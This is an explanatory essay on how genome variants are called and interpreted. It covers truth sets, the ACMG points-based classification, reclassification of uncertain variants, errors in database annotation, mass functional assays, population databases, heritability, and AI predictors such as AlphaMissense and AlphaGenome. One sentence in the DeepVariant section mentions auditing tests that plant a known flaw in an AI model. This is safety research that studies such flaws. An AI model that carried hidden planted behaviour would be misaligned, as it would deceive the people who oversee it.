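The project began with a woman from Utah whose cells many laboratories already studied. Its first truth set, published in 2014, combined 14 data sets from five sequencing technologies, processed with several mapping and variant-calling programs. Each technology tends to make its own kinds of mistake, so a variant that several of them find is probably real. Where the technologies disagreed, the researchers gave less weight to any that showed signs of misreading the position, such as poorly mapped reads. If they still could not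 decide, they left the position out of the test. Her family provided another check, because a child's variants should nearly always come from a parent. Laboratories can buy DNA from the same cells, sequence it and compare their results with the truth set.

Scoring compares a program's list of variants with the truth set, and gives two numbers:

- recall = true variants found / all true variants
- precision = true variants found / all variants reported

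Suppose one person's truth set has 4 million variants. A program with 99.5% recall and 99.5% precision would still miss 20,000 of them and report 20,000 that are not there.

In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration ran a public contest on this basis, and 20 teams submitted 64 lists. The best entries based on short reads scored above 99% overall, but made several times as many errors where reads are hard to place. The scores also depend on which positions the truth set includes. A later version covered 92% of the reference genome outside the sex chromosomes, including many difficult regions that earlier versions had left out. One list of variants from short reads showed eight times as many missed variants when scored against this version as against the previous one.

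Programmers can also use a truth set to train software. DeepVariant, which Google released in 2017, turns the reads at each position into something like a picture and uses a neural network to decide which letters the person has there. Google trained the network on Genome in a Bottle samples, and DeepVariant became one of the most accurate programs available. AI researchers apply the same idea in planted-behaviour tests, giving a model a known flaw to see whether an audit finds it.

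### Did an agreed answer make automation possible?

A possible explanation for the whole episode is that computers took over the steps with an agreed right answer, while people kept doing the others. Lossless compression fits this well, since anybody can unpack a file and check it against the original. Quality scores fit too, because researchers disagree about what counts as a good enough copy, and the archive still keeps the full scores.

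The truth set did not cause automation, since the Yale group could already price mapping and variant calling as cheap computer jobs in 2011, three years before the first truth set. Until then, programmers could test their programs on simulated reads whose true positions they knew, but a simulation contains only the errors its author thought of. The truth set gave laboratories a way to choose between automatic programs and let programmers see where theirs were failing.

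Read mapping is also an awkward case because laboratories adopted programs that could miss the best match, even though that match had an exact definition and other methods were guaranteed to find it. This was acceptable because variant calling pools about thirty reads at each position, so a few misplaced reads rarely change the result.

Other steps can be expensive even when they have a clear answer. A technician can measure whether the DNA has been properly prepared for the machine, but preparation was the most expensive step in the Norwegian cancer test. The difficulty is the physical work, not judgement. And software has taken over some of the work that has no agreed answer. In Scotland, filtering programs left about four variants per family for experts to judge, and other models now try to predict whether a variant is harmful.

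A weaker version of the explanation still fits these cases. Cheap, reliable checking helps people improve software and gives them reason to trust it, but whether a step becomes cheap also depends on how much of it is physical and how much error the next step can tolerate.

### What stayed hard

Repetitive regions remain the main technical problem. About half of the human genome is repeated sequence, and when a read comes from one of several nearly identical copies, no program can determine which one. More coverage doesn't help, because the extra reads are just as ambiguous. Longer reads do help, since they can extend past the repeat into unique sequence, but Muir and colleagues warned that many of the fast mapping programs were not suited to them. The first complete human sequence was not published until 2022, and it added about 8% of the genome that earlier versions lacked.

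Privacy has become a larger burden as the number of human genomes has grown. A patient cannot replace a stolen genome the way they could a stolen password, and Stephens and colleagues noted that methods for analysing data while it stays encrypted were too slow for general use. Archives therefore control who sees human data, and faster processors do not shorten the application for access. NCBI's *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System* (2026) describes new login and security rules for one such collection. Hospitals can also run private clouds for patient data, according to *Review of applications of high-throughput sequencing in personalized medicine*.

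Moving the data is still slow, but researchers now need to do it less often. They can send a small program to the computers where the files are stored and bring back only the results. NCBI, the part of the National Library of Medicine that runs the American archive, has published tables of gene activity for all its public human and mouse data, so users don't have to download the original files. Karasikov and colleagues built a compressed index that can be searched for any DNA sequence. They estimate that an index of all 67 petabases of public data would fit on a few consumer hard drives costing about $2,500. The index leaves out much of the detail in the raw reads, so it can help researchers find data but cannot replace the archive.

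Long-term storage is mainly a problem of who pays. A laboratory pays once to sequence a genome, but somebody must pay every year to keep the file. Muir and colleagues noted that a sequencing machine becomes cheaper per genome the more it is used, while the bill for rented storage and computing grows with the data. In 2020 the NIH working group warned that the American archive would soon outgrow its budget, nine years after the first attempt to close it. NCBI (2026) announced new standards for submissions in June, again citing the rapid growth of the data.

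## The case that the meaning of variants stayed scarce

By the mid-2010s a laboratory could accurately list the variants in a blood sample at a modest and falling price. The list does not show which variants matter, and *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation* counts that question among "the major bottlenecks in genomic medicine". This problem differs from the cost of expert teams that Mardis warned about. A hospital can hire more experts, but they cannot classify a variant if nobody has seen enough patients with it or tested what it does.

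### From 3.4 million variants to two

James Lupski, a geneticist at Baylor College of Medicine, has Charcot–Marie–Tooth disease, an inherited nerve disorder that weakens the feet and hands. He had studied the disease for many years without knowing which gene caused it in his family. In 2010 he and his colleagues published his genome. According to *Genetics of Charcot-Marie-Tooth (CMT) Disease*, this was the first case in which reading a whole genome gave diagnostic information. They narrowed the list of variants as follows.

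| Filter | Variants left |
|---|---|
| All single-letter differences from the reference genome | about 3,420,000 |
| In 40 genes already linked to this or similar diseases | about 3,150 |
| In the parts of those genes that code for protein | 54 |
| One on each copy of a gene that fits the family's disease | 2 |

The list of 40 genes cut the number of variants more than a thousandfold. It existed only because other researchers had spent years linking genes to nerve disease, family by family. Without it, the team would have had to sort through about 9,000 variants that change a protein, or about 560,000 that no database had recorded. Bigger databases make rarity a better filter today, but Mayo Clinic (2026) still reports 40,000 to 250,000 rare variants per genome.

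Both of Lupski's variants affect a gene called *SH3TC2*. One ends the protein early, and the other changes a single amino acid, one of the protein's building blocks. The disease is recessive, so it appears only when both copies of the gene are damaged, and in his family the people with the disease were those who had both variants. Other possible effects stayed unclear. The second variant also seemed linked to a different nerve abnormality in his father and grandmother, and the first to early signs of carpal tunnel syndrome.

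### The 2015 guidelines

A diagnostic laboratory cannot run a research project for every patient, so it needs a standard procedure for classifying variants. In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published one for genes that cause single-gene diseases. It has five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* recounts that the committee defined "likely" as more than 90% certain and called that definition arbitrary. The paper also cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories used the five classes.

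The guidelines list 28 criteria, which cover several kinds of evidence:

- **Frequency.** A variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a severe childhood disease.
- **Type of change.** A variant that stops the cell making the protein is more suspicious than one that swaps a single amino acid. Software predictions also count.
- **Laboratory tests.** Researchers may have measured what the variant does to the protein or to cells.
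- **Inheritance.** Relatives with the disease should have the variant. A variant that is new in an affected child, and absent from both parents, is also suspicious.
- **Symptoms.** The patient's illness may closely match the disease that the gene causes.

Each criterion is evidence that the variant is harmful or that it is benign, and each has a strength. The strengths for evidence of harm are supporting, moderate, strong and very strong. The 2015 rules specify which combinations are enough for each classification. For example, two moderate and two supporting criteria make a variant likely pathogenic, and adding a strong one makes it pathogenic. If the evidence fits no combination, or conflicts, the variant is of uncertain significance.

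Tavtigian and colleagues later showed that these rules work much like a probability calculation. *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (Laner, 2026) gives the values that laboratories now use.

| Strength | Odds in favour of harm | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 to 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4.33 to 1 | 2 |
| Strong | 18.7 to 1 | 4 |
| Very strong | 350 to 1 | 8 |

Evidence that a variant is harmless has negative points. A total of 10 or more is pathogenic, 6 to 9 is likely pathogenic, 0 to 5 is uncertain, and anything below zero is likely benign or benign. With *n* points, the odds and the probability that the variant is harmful are

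odds = 350^(*n*/8)

probability = odds / (odds + 9)

The 9 comes from a starting assumption that one such variant in ten is harmful, or odds of 9 to 1 against. Six points of evidence raise the probability that a variant is harmful from 10% to 90%, and ten points raise it to more than 99%.

Some variants are easy to classify. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* classifies variants in a gene linked to childhood glaucoma. One of them, p.Gly61Glu, scores 16 points, far above the threshold for calling a variant harmful. It gets 8 points for very strong evidence from patients with a second harmful variant on the other copy of the gene, 4 for strong evidence from families, 2 for its location in a critical part of the protein and 2 for moderate support from software.

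### A variant that stayed uncertain

Tise, Adelson and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *Not "just a VUS"* (VUS stands for variant of uncertain significance). In late 2023 a newborn with a failing heart and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood died in a Californian hospital. The symptoms fitted TRMU deficiency, a rare disorder of the cell's energy supply. Sequencing found the same rare variant on both copies of the *TRMU* gene, one from each parent. The child's doctor asked the laboratory to classify the variant as harmful, but the laboratory replied that only three criteria applied.

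| Evidence | Strength in 2015 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Absent or extremely rare in the general population | Moderate | 2 |
| Software predicts damage | Supporting | 1 |
| Symptoms fit the disease | Supporting | 1 |
| Total | | 4 |

Four points correspond to a probability of about 68%, well short of 90%. Many laboratories now count rarity as only supporting evidence, which would lower the total to three points and the probability to 50%.

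Proof that the variant destroys the protein would have added 8 points and settled the matter. The variant deletes five letters just before one of the gene's coding stretches, where the cell cuts out the non-coding sequence between stretches. The cell recognises where to cut partly by the letters AG. The deletion removes that A, but the remaining letters form another AG in the same place, so the cell may still cut correctly. Even if the cell skipped the whole coding stretch, the protein would lose only 18 amino acids. The laboratory concluded that it could not assume the protein was lost.

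In April 2025 the couple's second child died at eight weeks with nearly identical symptoms and the same variant on both copies of the gene. Two laboratories again refused to change the classification. One wrote that its analysts were still suspicious of the variant. The other wanted an experiment, or another affected relative or family.

The formula above helps to explain the refusal. If the variant had nothing to do with the disease, the second child would still have had a one in four chance of inheriting it from both parents, so the second death favours the variant by 4 to 1. Multiplying 18.7 by 4 gives odds of about 75 to 1, or a probability of 89%. The result is just as close in whole points, because 4 to 1 is slightly less than the 4.33 to 1 needed for 2 points, which leaves the total at 5 instead of 6. Neither laboratory published such a calculation, and either may have reasoned differently.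 The result would change if the symptoms counted for one more point. Tise and colleagues argue that they should, since few other conditions look like this one, and cite newer guidance that allows it.

The classification mattered because doctors are often reluctant to test a pregnancy for a variant of uncertain significance, and there is some evidence that treating TRMU deficiency before birth helps. Sequencing the family again, at any price, would not have resolved the uncertainty, because it would have found the same five missing letters.

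Tise's group asked five laboratories to reclassify 34 variants for which doctors thought the clinical evidence was strongest. Preparing a request took 63 minutes on average, and the laboratories upgraded only five of the variants.

### Changes to the rules since 2015

The 2015 guidelines remained the basis of practice in early 2026, with many amendments. ClinGen, an American programme that curates knowledge about genes and variants, has set up expert panels to adapt the rules to particular genes. Riggs (2026) counted 40 approved panels in April, with 76 in various stages of development. British laboratories follow ACGS (2024), which builds on the American framework. One of the original criteria has been dropped. It let a laboratory count another reputable source's verdict as evidence even when that source's reasons were unavailable.

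A full replacement, version 4.0, is in preparation. It makes the points system official, adds decision trees for applying each kind of evidence, and splits the uncertain class into low, middle and high. A variant counts as benign at −4 points or lower and as likely benign from −1.

Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, tested a draft of the standards on 30 variants, each classified by about 26 people. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of participants agreed on whether the variant was harmful, uncertain or harmless. The organisers gave everyone the same evidence, so the test measured whether people can follow the rules, not whether laboratories would find the same evidence or reach the right answer. The participants also doubted some of the results. The rules led all 26 to classify one variant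 as "likely benign" because of a single negative point from software, and 42% of them disagreed with that classification.

Lowering the evidence needed to classify a variant as "likely benign" reduces the number of uncertain variants without anybody learning anything new about them. This matters for any forecast that uncertain variants will soon disappear.

### How many variants are uncertain

Laboratories around the world submit their classifications to ClinVar, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. *ClinVar Miner*, a University of Utah website that tallies the database's contents, shows that 1,980,584 of 3,591,080 variants (55%) have at least one submission of uncertain significance. *A comparative survey of functional evidence use in hearing and vision loss* gives 57% for July 2025, including variants on which laboratories disagree. Clear classifications are even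 rarer among missense variants, which change one amino acid and are the kind that tests report most often. *Reclassification of VUS in BRCA1 and BRCA2* reports that about 2% of the some 4 million known missense variants have one.

Most of these variants are very rare. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), a statement of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, notes that 78% of the variants in ClinVar were each submitted by only one laboratory, so most have probably turned up in only one person. Testing more people finds some of these variants again but also uncovers new ones. People whose ancestry is poorly represented in research get uncertain results more often, because laboratories know less about which variants are common in their populations.

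### How often the answer changes

*Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* (Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues, 2024) tracked 151,368 variants at four American laboratories for between two and seven years. Only 3.3% changed class or subclass, and those that did were 4.3 times as likely to move towards benign as towards pathogenic. Variants at the high end of the uncertain range changed most often, at 10.2%, and no variant at the low end became pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

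Other studies found more reclassification. *Prevalence of variant reclassification following hereditary cancer genetic testing*, which covers 1.45 million people tested from 2006 to 2018, reports that 6.4% of unique variants were reclassified. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* reports 17.3%, with a median wait of three and a half years, and 90% of the changes were downgrades. The second study followed some variants for two decades and left out those that started as benign, which probably explains much of the difference.

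The low rates partly reflect how seldom laboratories reassess variants. Two of the laboratories in Bennett's study recorded every evaluation, and most of their variants had only one. Among variants assessed at least twice, 12% changed classification at one laboratory and 25% at the other. The share would probably be lower if every variant were reviewed, because laboratories tend to reassess a variant when a new patient or new evidence turns up.

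Mighton and colleagues put the share of reclassified uncertain variants that move towards benign at 75% to 95%. This is reassuring for most patients, but a sick patient whose variant proves harmless is left without an explanation. Upgrades are slow, taking 19 months on average according to *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) examined the records of 5,158 patients and found that at least 1.6% of classifications were out of date and that 26 updates had never reached the patient.

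### Minutes and hours per variant

Measurements of expert time per variant vary widely. *PathOS*, which describes software for cancer laboratories, reports that it takes half an hour to five hours to gather evidence on a new variant and calls careful curation the limiting factor in diagnostic laboratories. *ClinLabGeneticist*, which describes a rival program, reports one to two minutes for most variants and at most about 15. Both papers come from developers with a tool to promote, and they count different parts of the job.

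The variants that took one or two minutes were those without clear evidence of harm, while the slowest were those with many published reports. A reviewer can finish quickly when there is little to read. Software that fetches and summarises evidence saves time on well-studied variants, but a variant like the one in *TRMU* stays uncertain however fast the reviewer works.

*Exploring the strengths and limitations of AI-driven variant prioritization versus manual curation* estimates from experience that an expert needs four to eight hours per patient for hard cases, and that AI tools cut this to one or two. In 22 patients whose earlier tests had found nothing, the tools ranked variants inconsistently, particularly where no variant clearly explained the disease.

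### Copied answers in protein databases

The same gap between reading and understanding exists for proteins. By 2024 UniProt, the main public collection, held about 250 million protein sequences, nearly all translated from DNA by computer. Curators had reviewed about 570,000 entries, not all of them backed by experiments, so at most about 0.2% of the sequences had experimental evidence of what the protein does.

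Databases fill the gap by copying. A program finds the closest match to a new sequence among those already on file and gives the new protein the same function. This often works, because proteins with similar sequences usually have similar roles. But the match may have got its own label the same way, several steps away from any experiment. If each copy had a 10% chance of being wrong, 41% of labels would be wrong after five steps (1 − 0.9⁵). The real chance varies a great deal with how similar the sequences are, but later copies cannot correct an earlier mistake.

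*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes et al., 2009) measured how often databases mislabel proteins. It took 37 enzyme families whose chemistry had already been established by experiment and checked whether proteins labelled as members had the features that the reaction requires. In Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators review, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In three large databases that relied mainly on automatic labels, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups to which the families belonged. In ten families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong. In most of the errors, a program had correctly recognised the general kind of enzyme but wrongly assigned it the exact reaction of its nearest relative.

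These 37 families came from groups of related enzymes that are easy to confuse, so the figures may not hold for proteins in general. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) later tested 122 representative proteins that databases listed as one kind of oxidase, an enzyme that uses oxygen, to see whether each carried out its listed reaction. From the results and from comparisons with known enzymes, they inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in that class were mislabelled. They also compared the sequences in every class of a leading enzyme database with the experimentally studied members of the same class, and nearly 18% resembled none of them.

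Copied labels also create false agreement. Ten thousand entries labelled with the same function may all depend on one experiment or one mistake. Variant classification faces a similar risk, which is why the criterion that counted another laboratory's classification as evidence was dropped. Laner tells laboratories never to adopt a classification from a database, an article or an AI tool without looking for the underlying evidence.

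### Testing thousands of variants at once

If evidence is what's scarce, one remedy is to produce it in bulk. Traditional experiments tested one variant at a time, often years after a patient's test result. Newer methods test nearly every possible change to a gene in advance. Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two of these methods on ten genes in *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*.

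For seven genes they used saturation genome editing:

1. The researchers edit a large population of human cells so that each cell has one chosen change in the gene. The cells have only one copy of it, so there is no intact copy to hide the damage.
2. They let the cells grow. The chosen genes are ones that these cells need, so a cell with a broken version dies or falls behind.
3. They sequence the gene from the whole population at different times and count how often each variant appears. Variants that become rare have damaged the gene.

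For two of the other three genes, the team attached a fluorescent protein to each version of the gene's protein. Unstable versions break down, so the cells glow less. Cells secrete the third gene's protein, so the team labelled it with antibodies instead. A machine sorts the cells by brightness, and sequencing identifies the variants in each group. Both methods use cheap sequencing to count variants, so here the fall in its price helped researchers interpret variants as well as collect data.

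The ten genes yielded measurements for 62,215 variants. The team checked the genome-editing results against variants of known effect. Of the variants classified as damaging, 93% to 97% were pathogenic, and the test detected 94% to 97% of the pathogenic variants. The team then added published data for 30 more genes, converted all the measurements into points and combined them with software predictions.

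Of 16,115 uncertain variants in the 40 genes, 75% moved to a definite class. Of those, 11,184 became benign or likely benign and 951 became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The team also classified 62% of 90,530 possible variants that no one had yet reported, so a future patient with one of them could receive an answer immediately.

To check the method, Tejura and colleagues applied it to 10,228 variants that laboratories had already classified using all available evidence. It agreed with the laboratories on whether a variant was pathogenic or benign 69% of the time, classified 30% as uncertain, and reversed the classification of 67 variants (0.66%). Of those 67, 62 went from pathogenic to benign, the more dangerous mistake if the original classification was right. A smaller check, using classifications that did not rely on experiments or software, found a higher disagreement rate of 2.2%.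 About 5% of the new benign classifications rested on one negative point. The team estimates that evidence this weak would miss around 40% of pathogenic variants and recommends using those results with caution.

The 40 genes are about 1% of those that matter in the clinic, and the 12,135 variants resolved are well under 1% of the uncertain variants in ClinVar. Extending the approach to the rest is harder than repeating the same work.

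Each test detects only some kinds of damage. Counting surviving cells works only if the cells need the gene. Measuring the amount of protein misses a variant whose protein is plentiful but doesn't work. Tejura and colleagues also ran three smaller tests, on protein quantity, location in the cell and binding to other proteins. They ran all three on 30 genes, and at least one test found a fault in pathogenic variants for only two thirds of those genes.

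A laboratory also has to see how established pathogenic and benign variants score before it can interpret a new score, much as programmers needed a truth set for variant calling. Only eight of the 40 genes had enough known variants for the team to tune the software predictions to the gene. Most genes that still lack a test are less studied and have fewer known variants, so results are often hardest to interpret where a test would be most useful.

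Variants do not always leave a gene either fully working or broken. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* examines variants that leave the cancer gene *BRCA2* partly working and raise the risk of disease less than typical pathogenic variants do. Of 42 such variants that ClinVar consistently listed as uncertain, 18 moved to likely benign or likely pathogenic after testing, and 24 remained uncertain.

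### Diagnoses, new and old

Sequencing usually does not find the cause of a patient's illness. In the pilot of England's 100,000 Genomes Project, Smedley and colleagues (2021) sequenced 4,660 people from 2,183 families with undiagnosed rare diseases and found a diagnosis in 25% of cases. The figure is higher among patients whose disease is more likely to come from a single gene. The Deciphering Developmental Disorders study sequenced the exomes of more than 13,000 British and Irish children with severe conditions and diagnosed about 41% of them.

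In 2014, that study reported a diagnosis for 27% of its first 1,133 children. Wright and colleagues reanalysed the same children's data in *Making new genetic diagnoses with old data* (2018) and brought the total to 454, or 40%. Better software helped, but most of the new diagnoses involved genes that researchers had linked to developmental disorders in the meantime.

The largest such exercise, reported in *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed data from 6,004 families whom earlier testing had failed to diagnose. Systematic reanalysis diagnosed 506 of them (8.4%), and separate specialist reviews diagnosed another 249. The systematic reanalysis found 552 disease-causing variants, for the following reasons.

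| Why reanalysis succeeded | Variants |
|---|---|
| ClinVar had reclassified the variant | 187 |
| The project's own experts reclassified it | 210 |
| Researchers had newly linked the gene to a disease | 67 |
| Specialised software found a variant that standard methods miss | 88 |

About 84% of these variants therefore came from a change in what people knew or judged, and 16% from better detection. This is probably the best evidence that meaning was scarcer than data. It also qualifies the argument that experts are idle without new evidence, because the largest group consisted of variants that specialists upgraded when they reviewed the cases together. Some of the missing evidence was already known to them or in another hospital's records.

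The remaining 87% of families still had no diagnosis, and difficulty interpreting variants is only one possible reason. Some of their diseases may not have a single genetic cause, and others may come from variants in repetitive regions that short reads cannot place. Sequencing again with longer reads would help a few of those families.

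## The case that more data supplied the interpretation

Many of the diagnoses researchers found in old data became possible only because laboratories had since sequenced other people with damage to the same gene. Some people conclude that the shortage of interpretation is temporary, because each genome a laboratory reads helps it judge the next. With enough genomes, they argue, counting and pattern recognition could replace much of the work experts now do case by case.

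*AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (Albergotti, 2026) takes this idea furthest. Albergotti borrows the "bitter lesson" of computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that AI advanced fastest when researchers stopped building in their own knowledge and relied on more computing power. Albergotti expects new drugs to come from pattern recognition at scale, without a human-like understanding of the biology. He gives no figures, but human genetics has had cheap data long enough to provide some.

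### Counting variants in the general population

The simplest use of the data requires no knowledge of what a gene does. A variant that causes a severe disease cannot be much more common than the disease. *Using high-resolution variant frequencies to empower clinical genome interpretation* turns this into a limit. If one damaged copy of a gene is enough to cause the disease, then

highest credible frequency = prevalence × largest share of cases due to one variant × ½ ÷ penetrance

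Penetrance is the chance that a carrier falls ill. The ½ is there because frequency is measured per copy of the gene, and each person has two. The paper's main example is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about 1 person in 500. If no variant causes more than 2% of cases and half of all carriers fall ill, the limit is 0.00004, or one copy in 25,000. Among 60,000 people, who carry 120,000 copies, a harmful variant at that limit should turn up about five times, and the count will rarely exceed nine by chance. A variant that turns up fifty times almost certainly does not cause the disease. The limit is higher for recessive diseases, because people with one damaged copy stay healthy.

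Using the limit requires variant counts from a great many people, but until the mid-2010s the largest public collection of exomes covered about 6,500. The Exome Aggregation Consortium (ExAC) collected exomes that other groups had sequenced for their own studies, mostly of common diseases, and reprocessed them all with the same software. Of 91,796 exomes, it kept 60,706, all from unrelated adults without a severe childhood disease. *Analysis of protein-coding genetic variation in 60,706 humans* (Lek, Karczewski and colleagues, 2016) reports that a search for rare protein-changing variants left an average of 1,090 candidates per person with the older collection and 154 with ExAC.

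ExAC also showed that the existing lists of harmful variants contained many mistakes. The average participant carried about 54 variants that two widely used databases listed as disease-causing, and about 41 of these had a frequency above 1% in at least one population. The team re-examined the evidence for 192 such variants by hand. Only nine had enough evidence to link them to disease, usually a mild disease or one that many carriers never develop. Another 163 met the standard for benign or likely benign, and by December 2015 the databases had reclassified 126 of those. Eighteen of the variants had supporting evidence from laboratory experiments.

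The team chose these 192 variants because they were suspiciously common, so we can infer little about harmful variants in general from the 5% that survived. The databases also improved afterwards. *Reinterpretation of common pathogenic variants in ClinVar* repeated the exercise on 217 variants with a frequency above 0.5% in at least one population, and downgraded 40% of them. But the earlier mistakes had been serious. *Reassessment of Mendelian gene pathogenicity using 7,855 cardiomyopathy cases* found that 11.7% of ExAC participants had a variant that a database listed as a cause of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, nearly 60 times the share of people who have the disease.

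Variants that are missing from the data can be informative too. Lek and colleagues used known mutation rates to predict how many protein-shortening variants each gene should have, then compared the predictions with the numbers they found. In 3,230 genes, almost all of the expected variants were absent, which suggests that people who lose one copy of such a gene are less likely to survive or have children. Researchers had not yet linked 72% of these genes to any disease, but the counts suggest that many of them matter. The counts don't show what goes wrong when a copy is lost, and they miss some important genes. *BRCA1* looks unimportant on this measure, though variants in it greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, presumably because the cancers usually develop after people have had their children.

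The fourth version of ExAC's successor, the Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD), covers 807,162 people, with exomes from 730,947 and whole genomes from the other 76,215, according to gnomAD (2023). It lists about 786 million single-letter variants. The gnomAD (2026) update in March added no people, but it corrected the software that assesses whether a protein-shortening variant disables the gene. The software had not been flagging doubtful cases near the ends of genes.

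### Why rarity proves little

Finding a variant in many people can show that it is harmless, but rarity is only weak evidence that a variant is harmful. More than half of the variants in ExAC appeared only once. Even if a variant is missing from all 1.6 million copies in gnomAD, its true frequency could be as high as about one in 540,000, and many harmless variants are rarer than that. This is why the classification rules give rarity only one or two points.

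A believer in data could reply that the counts are still too small. Lek and colleagues point out that any particular single-letter change, even of the least frequent kind, arises about once per billion genome copies in each generation. The world's 8 billion people have 16 billion copies, so every such change should have arisen about 16 times in people now alive, unless it is fatal. For the most frequent kind of change, ExAC already contained 63% of the possible variants that leave the protein unaltered. If laboratories sequenced everybody, a variant's absence would be strong evidence that it is harmful, and a variant with several healthy carriers would usually be safe.

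That would also require knowing who is healthy. ExAC had no detailed medical information for the vast majority of its participants, which Lek and colleagues considered its most critical limitation. Some newer collections have this information. NIH (2026) announced that the All of Us programme, an American study, now offers more than 535,000 whole genomes and nearly 482,000 linked health records. Cheaper sequencing does not reduce the cost of following people's health for years.

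### Tracing inherited differences

Height, blood pressure and most common diseases depend on thousands of variants, each with a small effect. A trait's heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. For years, the variants geneticists could measure accounted for much less heritability than they estimated by comparing relatives, a gap they called missing heritability.

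In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing heritability in the whole genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank. The participants were of European ancestry and not close relatives, and the analysis covered about 40 million variants with a frequency above 0.01%. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more of these variants than others. If those pairs also tend to be more alike in height, the variants account for some of the differences in height. The differences in sharing are tiny, but a sample of this size contains about 60 billion pairs. The team then compared the result with a heritability estimate from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same study. The table gives averages across 34 traits.

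| Source | Share of heritability estimated from relatives | Part traced to particular variants |
|---|---|---|
| Common variants (1% or more) | 68% | 31% |
| Rare variants (0.01% to 1%) | 20% | 11% |
| Not accounted for | 12% | none |

The genomes therefore accounted for about 88% of the heritability. The share varied by trait, from 34% for the length of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, to about 80% for height and 129% for the level of one liver enzyme. The last figure exceeds 100% because both estimates are uncertain. Wainschtein works for Illumina, which benefits if whole genomes prove useful, but two other studies that used different methods and data also put average heritability at about 30%, according to The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*. The same article also argues that estimates from relatives are too high because relatives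 share an environment. If so, the genomes may have captured more than 88% of the true figure.

The 20% for rare variants may be somewhat too high, because the team began with 41 traits and kept only the 34 for which it could detect a contribution from rare variants.

This is perhaps the best result for the view that researchers mainly lacked data, since smaller samples had left too much uncertainty to settle the question. But it is far from an explanation, as the last column of the table shows. The method estimates the combined effect of 40 million variants without identifying any of them. When the team looked for individual variants, it found 12,129 associations, which account for roughly a quarter of the heritability that the genomes captured.

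Even a single association identifies only a location in the genome. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so the variant with the strongest statistical association may only be near the one that causes the effect. A non-coding variant may also act on a more distant gene, perhaps only in one tissue. One of the study's strongest results was a short deletion in a non-coding part of the gene *ASGR1*. Carriers have much higher levels of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme measured in blood tests, and the deletion is also linked to eight other traits. To find out how it affects these traits, researchers have to study what it does to the gene in living cells.

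Some associations do not reflect biology. Estimates for educational attainment and a test of reasoning were too high until the team corrected for where in Britain people were born. People from the same area share schools and local economies as well as ancestors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* notes that both camps in the dispute over heritability accept the new study but still disagree about what it shows.

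### How models learn what a variant does

Computer models try to fill this gap by predicting what a variant does. They learn in several ways, and the newest combine them.

One way uses evolution. A model reads many sequences and learns to predict a hidden or following letter from the letters around it. Natural selection has removed most damaging changes, so a letter that the model finds very unlikely is probably harmful there. The usual score is

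score = ln(probability of the variant letter ÷ probability of the usual letter)

If the model gives the usual letter a probability of 0.9 and the variant 0.001, the score is about −6.8, which suggests damage. The model doesn't need training data that labels which variants cause disease.

AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, learned from protein sequences in this way, then learned to separate variants common in humans and other primates from variants nobody had observed. It rated 32% of the 71 million possible missense variants as likely harmful and 57% as likely harmless, and left 11% undecided. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, applies the evolutionary method to DNA, using about 9 trillion letters from all kinds of living things. Its developers reported more than 90% accuracy on *BRCA1* variants, but it trailed AlphaMissense on single-letter changes in coding DNA.

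AlphaGenome, a later Google DeepMind model, learns from laboratory measurements. It takes a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements from human and mouse cells, such as how active each gene is and where the cell cuts out non-coding sequence. To judge a variant, a researcher compares the model's predictions with and without the change. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports that the model matched or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects.

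In September 2026 Google DeepMind ran AlphaGenome on all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome. Its *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) presents the results, along with a score called AVI that combines AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense. Agentpedia's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), an unofficial guide, explains that the score comes from a model trained to distinguish variants with a frequency above 0.1% from rarer ones. This in effect makes databases like gnomAD training data.

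The guide also gives test results on variants that laboratories had classified in ClinVar. Those classifications were not used as training labels. The measure combines precision and recall. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses at random scores the share of harmful variants in the test.

| Type of variant | AVI | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the protein | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| In a non-coding stretch within a gene | 0.76 | 0.44 |
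| In coding DNA, but leaves the protein the same | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| In the untranslated end of a gene | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| In the untranslated start of a gene | 0.26 | 0.27 |

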